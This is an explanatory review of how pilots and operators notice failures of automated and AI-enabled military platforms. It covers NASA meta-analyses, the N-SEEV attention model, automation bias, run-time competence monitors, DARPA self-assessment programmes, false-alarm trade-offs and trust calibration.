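A researcher can properly surprise each pilot only once, so a single experiment on off-nominal events produces very little data. Two overlapping analyses for NASA therefore pooled many experiments. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) used 26 studies, and *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) used 25. In the studies that Hooey and colleagues selected, nobody had trained the pilots for the event or hinted that it might happen. The event also had a clear beginning and required a measurable response, such as pressing a button. Typical events were an aircraft on the runway, a warning light or a faulty instruction from air traffic control.

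Both teams added up the events across studies instead of averaging each study's result:

pooled miss rate = events missed in all studies ÷ events presented in all studies

Pooling events across studies gives large studies more weight. If pilots missed 1 event out of 5 in one study and 30 out of 50 in another, the pooled miss rate is 31 out of 55, or 56 per cent, whereas the average of the two rates is 40 per cent.

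Overall, the pilots missed 32 per cent of the events, although every event was clearly visible to anyone who expected it and looked in the right place. The table shows how the miss rate varied. A head-up display projects flight data into the pilot's view of the outside world. A highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned route as a path through the air, and in these studies it was on the instrument panel.

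| Comparison | Higher or equal miss rate | Lower or equal miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expectancy, all events | First event: 48% | Later events: 29% |
| Expectancy, events outside the window | First event: 50% | Later events: 23% |
| Expectancy, events in the cockpit | First event: 41% | Later events: 41% |
| Location | In the cockpit: 39% | Outside the window: 29% |
| Head-up display, outside events | With the display: 36% | Without it: 27% |
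| Highway-in-the-sky, outside events | With the display: 45% | Without it: 22% |

The highway-in-the-sky display had a larger effect than the other display, probably because it was so absorbing that pilots looked out of the window less. Part of the danger is that it makes routine flying easier, so a designer who tested it only on routine flights would see only the benefit.

When an event appeared in the cockpit, pilots were no more likely to miss the first one than a later one. Hooey and colleagues suggested that pilots know from real flying that instruments show faults fairly often, so the first fault in a simulator did not truly surprise them. Drone operators get nearly all their information from a screen, so the cockpit figures are the closer match for them. Those figures suggest that operators may keep missing events on their displays even after they have seen one.

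The effect of location is less certain than the table implies. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper from the same project, reports the opposite result, with miss rates of 55 per cent for events outside the window and 19 per cent for events in the cockpit. Yet its conclusion describes an advantage for events in the forward view, in agreement with the other two papers.

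The studies have other limitations. Many tested pilots flying alone, and a second pilot would probably catch some of the misses. All of the studies are from 2009 or earlier, and none of the events required the pilot to work out a fault from several clues, as the operator of an AI-enabled platform often must. The analysts had hoped to include real accidents, but they could not calculate a miss rate from the relevant reports because the pilots eventually noticed the problem in nearly all of them. The reports also rarely showed how long the pilots took to notice.

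### The N-SEEV model of noticing

Wickens and colleagues used the pooled miss rates to test N-SEEV, a computer model that predicts where pilots look and whether they notice an event. The N stands for noticing, and the other letters stand for four influences on where the eyes go next:

- **Salience** is how strongly something stands out from its background. A flashing red light has high salience.
- **Effort** is the work of moving the gaze, which increases with the distance between displays.
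- **Expectancy** is how far the pilot expects to see something new in a place. The model estimates it from how often that place changes.
- **Value** is the importance of a task multiplied by the relevance of the display to that task. A display that serves two tasks gets the sum of both values.

The model combines them into a score for each display and for the view outside:

attractiveness = salience − effort + expectancy + value

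Analysts can give the four terms different weights. The simulated eye moves partly at random but is more likely to go to a place with a higher score. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events*, give the example of two places that both score 2, so the eye is equally likely to stay or move.

The analyst then adds an off-nominal event, which raises its location's score until the eye lands there. The eye fixates on two places per second. If it has not reached the event after 15 fixations (7.5 seconds), the model counts a miss. The computer repeats this 1,000 times, and the share of misses is the predicted miss rate.

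Suppose that an F-22's display shows the status of a CCA in a small box at one edge. The box is far from the instruments the pilot uses most, so looking at it takes effort. It rarely changes, so expectancy is close to zero. Its value may be high, but the pilot's own flying has a higher value. A designer who can't move the box can do little except make it more salient.

Wickens and colleagues compared the model with the pooled data in six conditions. The model predicted that pilots would miss 39 per cent of first events outside the window and 29 per cent of later ones. Pilots had actually missed 50 per cent and 23 per cent. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the data, and four were within 7. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.73.

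The correlation of 0.73 is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. It accounts for about half of the variation and is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which with only six points requires a correlation above about 0.81. Two of the six points also describe the same condition. The analysts chose the setting for "somewhat expected" events, and kept the 7.5-second limit, partly because these values fitted the data best. The model is probably good enough to rank two display layouts but not to forecast how many failures a crew will miss.

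The model's largest error was in the effect of surprise on the miss rate for outside events. It predicted an increase of 10 percentage points, but the actual difference was 27 points. Wickens and colleagues offered two explanations. The studies of first events more often used the highway-in-the-sky display, which may account for part of the gap. The first failure may also differ in kind from later ones, because before it pilots may not be thinking about failure at all, rather than thinking it unlikely.

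### Complacency, automation bias and the first failure

Complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than its reliability warrants. If an operator has checked a drone's classifications 500 times without finding a mistake, they should probably spend less time on the next check and more on other work. This becomes complacency when the operator keeps checking less in conditions where that record no longer applies. The display may not show that conditions have changed.

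High reliability makes operators more likely to miss failures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a platform's software can therefore make its remaining failures harder to catch.

Hooey and colleagues thought complacency partly explained why pilots noticed less when they had advanced cockpit equipment. In one of their comparisons, pilots missed an error in an air traffic control instruction 69 per cent of the time when the instruction arrived as text over a datalink, and 33 per cent of the time when they heard it. They may have trusted the text too readily, but they may also take in speech better than writing, so the comparison does not isolate complacency. The 33 per cent figure comes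 from only 18 people in one study.

Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to what an automated system reports. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when it fired on a British jet. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. An example is a pilot who lets a collaborative combat aircraft keep searching in haze because it has reported no fault.

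Kahn and colleagues measured errors of commission in a military task. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then received advice, some of it deliberately wrong, from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

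In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These rates include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, which is the better guide to what happens when an AI aid fails. The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice, which both groups failed to follow in about 45 per cent of trials. (Some of these people may simply have been confident in their first answer.)

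The result suggests that military education helps, but the experiment cannot show this because the cadets also knew more about AI and took part three years after the public, when AI tools had become much more common. The task also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only if they received advice. Omission may be the more serious risk for an operator supervising a platform that normally works.

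The pooled pilot data are the closest evidence here for the first-failure effect, since pilots missed half of the first events outside the window but less than a quarter of the later ones. But often nothing the pilot relied on had failed. For example, the event might be another aircraft on the runway. The data therefore show that surprise makes people worse at noticing, but only suggest what happens when a trusted platform breaks down. Pilots may also improve less after the first event in real operations. After one surprise in an experiment, they can guess that the researchers have planned another, whereas a pilot on patrol may not meet a second failure for months. Instructors can use the first-failure effect by exposing trainees to failures.

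### Whether more automation means worse failures

If operators lose track of what automation does for them, giving it more of the work should make its failures harder to handle. Researchers test this by comparing degrees of automation, which combine how much of the work the machine does and how late in the process it steps in. Slides from NASA use a collision-avoidance aid as an example. At a low degree, the aid displays all nearby aircraft, and at a higher one, only the most threatening. It can also suggest options, such as climbing or turning left, or make the decision and order the pilot to climb.

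*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell. But when the automation failed, the more the machine had been doing, the worse operators performed, because they had lost awareness of the situation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

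The finding presents designers with a trade-off. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) that selects its own search pattern and reports only its conclusions may find more targets most of the time than one that prompts the pilot to choose, but when it fails, the pilot knows less about what it has been doing.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested for the predicted trade-off with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room and did not find it. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the existing evidence for the trade-off was weak for complex work. In a later exchange, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree. If so, results from laboratory tasks may be a poor guide to power stations or air battles.

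Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues disputed this in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, arguing that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limited what the study could show. They have a point, because failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none, especially when expert participants are scarce. But the study's nuclear operators resemble trained military crews more than most laboratory volunteers do. The trade-off is a good reason to test a highly automated platform with its automation failing, though it does not reliably predict how badly a trained crew will cope.

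More recent research on AI-based aids mostly concerns automation bias and does not test the trade-off itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of those that found it gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. When experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

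Time pressure in combat might cancel this advantage of expertise. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task.

Expertise seems to protect people better against bad advice than against failing to look. The participants in the NASA analyses were also pilots, yet they missed about a third of the events. Experts can check a doubtful recommendation against what they know, but that knowledge doesn't help if they haven't seen the warning.

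### Displays and alerts that help

Adding voice to text produced the clearest improvement in the NASA data. Pilots missed 69 per cent of errors in instructions that arrived by text alone, but 38 per cent when they also heard the instruction. The gain was largest for instructions that were possible to carry out but unsafe, such as an order to turn onto an occupied taxiway. For these, the miss rate fell from 85 to 50 per cent. Hooey and colleagues suggested that pilots could get a similar benefit by reading text messages aloud to each other. A single-seat pilot has no crewmate to do this with, but a drone could send its most important messages as speech.

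Drawing the instructed route on a map helped less, and made no difference to detection overall. For unsafe but possible instructions, the miss rate fell from 86 to 75 per cent with the map, a difference just short of statistical significance. A map can show a conflict, but the pilot still has to look at the map and recognise it.

N-SEEV also predicts miss rates for changes that the pooled studies did not compare, although nobody has measured these in pilots. In the model runs by Gore and colleagues, position mattered much more than colour. Simulated pilots missed 57 per cent of dull changes low in the cockpit and 22 per cent of the same changes beside the main flight instrument. Colouring the change amber reduced the second figure to 18 per cent, and red did no better than amber. Operators may also learn to ignore brighter alerts if a run-time monitor raises too many false alarms.

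The model predicted that mental load would make pilots more likely to miss even visible events. A pilot keeping clear of heavy traffic in cloud while dealing with an engine failure would miss 64 per cent of events outside the window. Narrowing the pilot's field of view in the model, to represent the mental effort of diagnosing the engine, raised this to 83 per cent.

The model also predicted that pilots would miss 60 per cent of events in which something disappeared from the main flight instrument, compared with 22 per cent when a dull mark appeared there. Laboratory research has also found that disappearances are harder to notice. A display that marks a lost link by removing the drone's symbol therefore uses one of the least noticeable signals. Keeping the symbol at its last known position and adding a prominent warning would be better.

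## How a platform detects that it is outside its design limits

A spoken warning helps a pilot only if software on the platform has first detected a problem. This is difficult because software built for one set of conditions usually keeps producing answers in another. For example, an image classifier trained on desert images will still label every object in images taken through sea haze. Engineers therefore add separate checks on the platform's inputs, the software's confidence, the platform's movements or its chances of finishing the task. All of these checks miss some problems and raise some false alarms.

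### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input resembles the data on which engineers trained the software. The detector usually works on features, which are numbers that summarise an image, such as its contrast. A simple version stores the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the training images, then measures how far a new image lies from those means:

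out-of-distribution score = sum over all features of ((value − training mean) ÷ training standard deviation)²

Suppose the training images for a CCA had a mean contrast of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a mean brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20 (all figures invented). A hazy image with a contrast of 20 and a brightness of 130 is 3 standard deviations from the mean in contrast and 0.5 in brightness, so it scores 3² + 0.5², or 9.25. If the engineers set the threshold at 9, the detector raises an alert. Real detectors may use thousands of features and account for correlations between them.

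A high score means that the image is unusual, but the classification may still be correct. A strange cloud above a clearly visible ship may raise the score without affecting the identification of the ship. A well-painted decoy may have ordinary contrast and brightness, so the detector doesn't warn the pilot when the classifier misclassifies it.

Scoring each part of an image separately helps with the cloud. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) uses these regional scores to steer a vehicle away from unfamiliar areas. The four planning schemes that used the scores succeeded in most of the test scenarios, although in some, turning away from unfamiliar areas was not enough. A controller without the scores generally took the shortest paths when it succeeded, so caution lengthened the journey. Avoidance is also a poor fit for some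 missions, such as sending a drone to search an unfamiliar coast.

### Confidence and calibration

A typical classifier also reports a confidence level. For each image, it calculates a score for each of its classes, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent, and outputs the most probable class with its probability. If the only classes are "bomber", "fighter" and "airliner", the software has to divide 100 per cent among them even when the camera is pointing at a flock of birds.

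Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that the software is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent. To measure the mismatch, engineers group the predictions by confidence and compare each group with its results:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of predictions × gap between its average confidence and its accuracy)

Suppose a classifier makes 600 predictions at 95 per cent confidence and gets 93 per cent of them right, then makes 400 at 70 per cent confidence and gets 60 per cent right. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10, or 5.2 percentage points. Engineers can reduce this error by adjusting the reported confidence to match test results, but the adjustment fits only the conditions of those tests. In haze, the same classifier might still report 95 per cent confidence and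 be right half the time.

A classifier can have a low calibration error and still report confidence scores that don't help the pilot. If it reports 60 per cent confidence for every image and is right 60 per cent of the time, its calibration error is zero, but the pilot can't tell from the scores which identifications to check.

Overconfidence can also affect a learned policy, the part of the software that chooses actions. If the policy learned in a simulator where a manoeuvre always worked, its confidence reflects the simulator rather than conditions at sea. One remedy is to check the confidence itself, as Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) did in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*. They started with a robot's estimate of its chance of completing a task and added a second assessment of whether that estimate was correct. This could catch kinds of overconfidence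 that have occurred before, but like any check that relies on past cases, it may fail in a new one.

### Spoofed sensors

A false satellite signal can pass both of these tests because the position it gives looks like any other position. The usual defence is to compare that position with one from an independent source, such as an inertial unit, which calculates the aircraft's position from measured accelerations. The monitor raises an alert when the two positions differ by more than a set tolerance.

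A sudden jump of two kilometres is easy to catch this way, but a patient adversary can shift the false position by one metre per second. Navigation software normally uses satellite positions to correct the small errors that build up in the inertial estimate, so that estimate follows the false signal. After ten minutes, the aircraft is 600 metres off course, though the two positions may never have differed by more than a tolerance of 20 metres (figures invented). Engineers can keep a second inertial estimate free of satellite corrections, which will eventually expose the attack when it differs from the satellite position by more than the inertial unit's own errors could cause. A second satellite receiver helps less because the same transmitter may deceive both.

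### Monitors that switch to a simpler controller

Some run-time monitors act without waiting for the operator. The platform has an advanced controller, often with learned components, and a simple one that engineers have verified, meaning they have shown that it keeps the platform within set limits under stated assumptions. The monitor uses the platform's position, speed and intended action to calculate whether the simple controller could still prevent a violation if the advanced one stayed in charge a moment longer. It switches to the simple controller while there is still time to prevent a violation.

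For a drone boat approaching an obstacle, the calculation can be short:

switching distance = speed × time needed to switch + stopping distance

Suppose a boat moving at 10 metres per second needs 2 seconds to switch and 30 metres to stop. It must start switching at least 50 metres from the obstacle. Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighters applies the same principle to terrain.

The monitor can work without identifying why the advanced controller is about to make a mistake, and engineers can verify the monitor and the simple controller without verifying a neural network. This makes it the best of the methods for dangers that engineers can write down as a limit, such as a boat getting too close to an obstacle. It doesn't prevent other errors, such as the boat misidentifying a ship.

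A monitor also depends on its inputs and model. If the boat's position estimate is wrong by 50 metres, the boat may switch too late. A monitor that used the same wrong weight and balance figures as the YFQ-42A's autopilot might not have detected a problem before the crash.

The simple controller's action must also be safe in the circumstances. Idling was not safe for the group of drone boats in May 2025. The operator also needs to know when the platform has switched to the simple controller, because a drone circling for safety may look like one with a jammed rudder.

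### Forecasts of success on the task

An operator mainly wants to know whether the platform can still do its job. Generalized outcome assessment is meant to estimate this directly. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, gave a robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, a task, and a threshold for success, such as reaching the goal within 60 seconds. The software simulates the task several times and compares the runs that meet the threshold with those that don't, giving more weight to runs further from it. The result is a score between 0 and 1, which the operator can see as a label ranging from "very bad confidence" to "very good confidence".

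The weighting matters when failures are rare but serious. In an invented example, eight of ten simulated runs finish 10 seconds early and the other two finish 40 seconds late. The robot succeeds in 80 per cent of runs, but the early and late results roughly balance when weighted by the number of seconds, because 8 × 10 equals 2 × 40.

A forecast made before departure soon goes out of date if conditions change, and a full simulation takes too long to repeat constantly. Conlon and colleagues therefore added a quick check, which the robot ran every second. It compares the robot's actual position with the positions that the simulator predicted for that moment:

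surprise index = total probability of all positions less likely than the observed one

An index near 1 means the robot is where the simulator predicted, and an index near 0 means its position is very surprising. If the prediction was 10 metres from the start with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the robot has travelled only 8 metres, the index is about 0.05. The robot calculates an index for each quantity the designers chose to monitor and takes the lowest. If this falls below a threshold, the robot repeats the full forecast and reports the result.

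The quick check's index fell in response to surprises in both simulated and live tests, each with 20 runs per condition. In simulation, the index averaged 0.88 when the simulator included a rough patch on the route, 0.16 when it left the patch out, and 0.08 when an unknown wall blocked the way. In live tests with a wheeled robot, the index averaged 0.91 with known sandbags, 0.60 with unexpected ones, and 0.26 with a box in the robot's path.

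The quick check took 0.003 seconds on average, but each full forecast in the simulation experiments took about 46 seconds, in which time a CCA at 450 knots would fly nearly six nautical miles. A faster computer or a cruder simulator would shorten this time, but the cruder simulator would make the forecast less reliable.

The tests also made perception easy. In the live tests, tags identified the obstacles to the robot, and laboratory cameras tracked the robot's position. Outside the laboratory, a robot may detect an obstacle without identifying it as cardboard or concrete. Its forecast will then be wrong, because it can only simulate a problem it has recognised.

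Repeating the forecast seems worthwhile when conditions change. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes an earlier simulation in which a robot chose which of three places to deliver cargo to. Each version of the robot made 100 attempts in each environment. The robot that updated its forecast made significantly more deliveries than the one that forecast only at the start when the obstacles moved after departure, but the two did equally well when the obstacles stayed put.

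*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, describes a robot that tracks whether the assumptions behind its design hold and uses the result to predict its performance. One assumption might be that the robot moves forward when its wheels turn. This method comes close to checking the design limits directly, but it covers only the limits that the designers thought to write down.

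### What operators do with the forecasts

The best evidence on how people respond to such forecasts comes from an online experiment with 155 participants, reported in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022). Each participant was asked to get a simulated robot across a grid with debris and craters, most of it hidden at first. They could drive the robot themselves, let it drive or abort the task, and could change their minds at any time. They lost bonus points if the robot fell into a crater, fewer if they aborted, and a small amount for each move they made by hand.

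In some sets of tasks, the robot reported its confidence before setting off. For some participants, the report was based on 100 simulated runs of the task. Others received a random label, to imitate a robot that assesses its own ability poorly. Every participant also did a set of tasks without reports.

Teams failed significantly less often with the simulation-based reports than without any report. They also aborted more often, so part of the improvement may have come from giving up on difficult tasks. Aborting can be the right decision when a failure means losing the robot.

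The researchers measured reliance by comparing who made the moves:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) ÷ all moves

A value of +1 means the robot did all the driving, and −1 means the participant did. Participants took more control when the report was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "good" or "very good", as the researchers had hoped. But they tended to follow accurate and inaccurate reports alike. A wrongly favorable report could therefore do more harm than no report, because it would discourage the operator from checking.

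Participants' self-reported trust rose only slightly with the simulation-based reports, and the difference was not statistically significant. A companion paper, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed's *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (2022), lists increased trust among its results. However, both papers come from the same 155-person study, according to the project page *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, so the second is not independent confirmation. The effect on people's choices is more convincing, but it was measured in a grid game with small bonuses, which is very different from operating in a cockpit.

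There is less evidence about forecasts that change during the task. In ten live demonstrations in the 2024 paper, the robot met an obstacle and reported "very bad confidence", and the supervisor steered it past and then handed control back. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew what the reports meant, so the demonstrations show that the system works but not that it helps an ordinary operator. In a later study, 21 participants were in charge of a live exploring robot while doing other tasks. Its project page, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, gives the design but no results. *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's study of the idea outside the laboratory, at the Mars Desert Research Station.

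### Two DARPA programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has run two programmes on machines that monitor themselves. It announced one of them, Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), in January 2019. DARPA (2019) explained that autonomous systems could not tell their human partners when changes in weather or lighting affected their competence. DARPA's *CAML* adds that learning systems could not report how complete their training was for a task or how likely they were to succeed at it.

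*Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes a plan for researchers to develop systems that can identify the conditions they have experienced and the strategies they use, and that take their own competence into account while learning. The plan called for three years of research and one year of demonstrations.

Published work from CAML includes two of the methods described above. The first release of MindfuL, software from BAE Systems and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), could detect when a system had entered an environment it had not been trained for, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*. This is a form of out-of-distribution detection. Draper, an engineering company, worked with the University of Colorado Boulder on a simulated surveillance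 drone that had to collect data from a radio tower without an adversary detecting it. Before the mission, the drone forecast its own results, accounting for factors such as battery life and the environment. Draper presents the work as a way to build trust with humans, but does not describe measuring that trust.

DARPA's Learning Introspective Control (LINC) programme, announced in August 2021, goes further by having the platform adapt. Military vehicles stay in service for decades, and crews keep adding equipment. The programme's manager, John-Francis Mergen, said these changes alter a system's safe operating limits in ways its designers could not have anticipated (DARPA, 2021). After damage or modification, the operator bears the burden of recovery and control, according to *LINC* (2022), a summary from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. LINC was meant to let a vehicle adjust its own control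 laws, the rules that turn a desired motion into commands to its rudder or engines. It was also meant to give the operator guidance and situational awareness (DARPA, *Learning Introspective Control*).

Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, worked with MIT to develop an adaptive control system called FALCON and tested it on uncrewed boats 1.5 metres long. By August 2024 it had moved on to a 5-metre boat, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Vehicle Control* (2024). In late 2025 the team had a small boat and a large one hold their positions relative to each other, according to Aurora. These accounts are brief and based on the company's own information, and such boats are far simpler than a damaged warship.

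A boat that adapts to a failing engine may hide the fault from its operator, as Bainbridge warned. The part of LINC that informs the operator is therefore as important as the part that controls the vehicle.

### False alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if off-nominal conditions are rare. Suppose the platform's software makes a check in every decision window, a short period such as 10 seconds, and 1 window in 200 is off-nominal. The detector catches 95 per cent of these and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal windows. (All figures here and in the rest of the section are invented.)

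Of 20,000 windows, 100 are off-nominal, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 995 false alarms in the 19,900 normal windows. Only 95 of its 1,090 alerts, or about 9 per cent, are true. With 10-second windows, the pilot receives about 20 alerts an hour, of which fewer than two are true.

Conlon and colleagues used a surprise threshold of 0.05 in their live demonstrations. By definition, a correct prediction still produces an index below 0.05 about 5 per cent of the time, causing false alarms by chance. Surprises in neighbouring seconds often have the same cause, so there would be fewer separate alarms than this rate suggests.

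People respond less to an alarm that is usually false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Suppose the pilot acts on the same share of alerts as prove true, a pattern known as probability matching. The detector catches 95 of the 100 off-nominal windows, but the pilot acts on only about 8 of them. A higher threshold might reduce the windows caught to 80 and the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent. About 45 per cent of alerts would then be true, and the same pilot would act on about 36 of the off-nominal windows, so the team would be more effective with the less sensitive detector.

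The table compares several settings. With graded alerts, the software issues a warning above the higher of two thresholds and a quieter caution between them.

| Setting | Off-nominal windows caught, out of 100 | False alerts in 19,900 normal windows | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95 | 995 | 9% |
| Higher threshold | 80 | 100 | 45% |
| Graded alerts: warnings | 80 | 100 | 45% |
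| Graded alerts: cautions | 15 | 895 | 2% |
| Low threshold, two windows in a row | 90 | 50 | 64% |

Graded alerts keep the warnings credible without discarding weaker evidence. But only about one caution in 60 is correct, so a caution should not interrupt the pilot. It could change the colour of a symbol or trigger a slower, more accurate software check.

Waiting for two alerts in a row has the best results in the table, but the calculation assumes that false alarms occur independently. Glare from the sun could easily cause ten in succession. Waiting also takes another 10 seconds, which may be too long if the aircraft is about to act on a wrong identification.

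Software can also learn when an interruption is worthwhile. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a study in which each participant supervised a real robot as it explored, in three 10-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts at a fixed threshold and one with alerts from a learned policy. After an alert, participants decided whether the robot needed help and, if so, marked a point on the map for it to drive to. The robot's own software got stuck in narrow passages or went back and forth, whereas in a Wizard of Oz study a hidden operator would have controlled the robot. The study is therefore a fairer test of alerts, though a learned alert policy may itself be unreliable in conditions it has not encountered.

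The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The low threshold gives about 10 false alarms for each true one, so it is better than having no alerts only if missing an off-nominal window does more than about 10 times as much harm as a false alarm. The harm would easily be that large if the platform missed an airliner during the window, but not if the window only produced a slightly blurred image of empty sea. The calculation should also include the harm false alarms do by slowing the pilot's response to the next true one.

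The share of alerts that are true also changes during a flight. If 1 window in 10 is off-nominal in haze, about 68 per cent of the same detector's alerts there are true, compared with 9 per cent over the whole flight. A pilot who has learned to ignore the alerts in clear air may keep ignoring them in haze, where most are true. Engineers could reduce this risk by raising the threshold in clear air and lowering it in haze, provided that the platform can distinguish the two conditions.

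## Setting the right level of trust

An alert helps only if the pilot gives it the right weight, which depends partly on how much the pilot trusts the platform. Haze or a jammed signal can make a reliable platform unreliable in seconds, so more trust is not always better.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a widely used definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, whether machine or person, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. A pilot who could foresee everything a CCA would do, or who had nothing to lose if it failed, would not need to trust it.

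Operators form beliefs about a platform from experience, displays and what colleagues tell them. These beliefs shape their trust, and trust shapes what they intend to do. They usually act on an intention to rely on the platform, for example by letting it finish a search. Workload, self-confidence and time pressure can interrupt this sequence. For example, an operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

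The distinction between trust and reliance matters when engineers look for a remedy. If pilots trust a platform but keep overriding it because its display doesn't show where it is heading, the engineers should fix the display, since persuading the pilots to trust the platform more would not help.

Lee and See also described three kinds of information that people base their trust on: the machine's performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. Performance is a particularly weak basis in off-nominal conditions, because good performance in clear air is little evidence of how the machine will perform in haze. A pilot who also knows that the classifier was trained on desert images has a reason to doubt it over the sea before it makes a mistake there.

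### Why one level of trust cannot be right

Over-trust is trust that exceeds what a platform can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for instance, followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Under-trust falls short of what the platform can do and wastes its abilities, as when operators in some paper mills rejected their automated controllers.

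An operator whose trust matches a platform's average reliability can still trust it too much in poor conditions. Suppose a CCA identifies 95 per cent of ships correctly in clear air and 50 per cent in haze, and spends nine-tenths of its time in clear air and the rest in haze. (All figures in the worked examples from here to the end of the section are invented.) Its average accuracy is 90.5 per cent. A pilot whose trust matches this average trusts the aircraft slightly too little in clear air and far too much in haze.

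This pilot's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity. Trust has high temporal specificity if it follows moment-to-moment changes in the machine's ability, and high functional specificity if it differs between functions, so that a pilot can doubt the CCA's identifications while trusting its flying. Trust also needs good resolution, meaning that a large change in ability produces a large change in trust.

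Choosing sceptical operators would not necessarily help. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured people's complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on the complacency scale detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. One possible explanation is that people who trust readily are also better at adjusting their trust. This is only a conjecture, but it is a reason not to select operators by their general attitude to machines.

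### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. One common questionnaire (Schaefer, 2016) has 14 items. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) argues that questionnaires address the attitude itself, but that people interpret the same words differently and imagine robots in different ways. It proposes using surveys before a mission but not during one, when a pop-up question would be a distraction.

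The alternatives are to observe what operators do or to record how their bodies respond. The table compares the three approaches.

| Measure | What researchers record | Main weakness in off-nominal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Answers to statements about the platform | Operators are too busy to answer, and the outcome may colour what they report later. |
| Reliance behaviour | Overrides, checks, delegated tasks and response times | Operators override or rely on a platform for many reasons besides trust. |
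| Physiological signals | Heart rate, sweating, brain activity and eye movements | Danger and workload can cause the same changes as distrust. |

Pilots may override automation for reasons other than distrust. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews some 200 hours of tests in Canada between 2021 and 2023 with a small two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, fly and land by itself. Although the crew considered the taxiing low-risk, the test pilot sometimes took over out of impatience, because the software accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot. If trust had been measured by counting overrides, these takeovers would have been mistaken for a lack of trust.

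Other behaviour in the same tests was easier to interpret. During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software, and in cruise the hand moved away. But the study estimated trust only afterwards, when two test pilots and three engineers watched the recordings and judged how much they had trusted the aircraft. They based their judgements partly on signs such as the hand movements, so the estimates are not independent evidence that a hovering hand indicates low trust.

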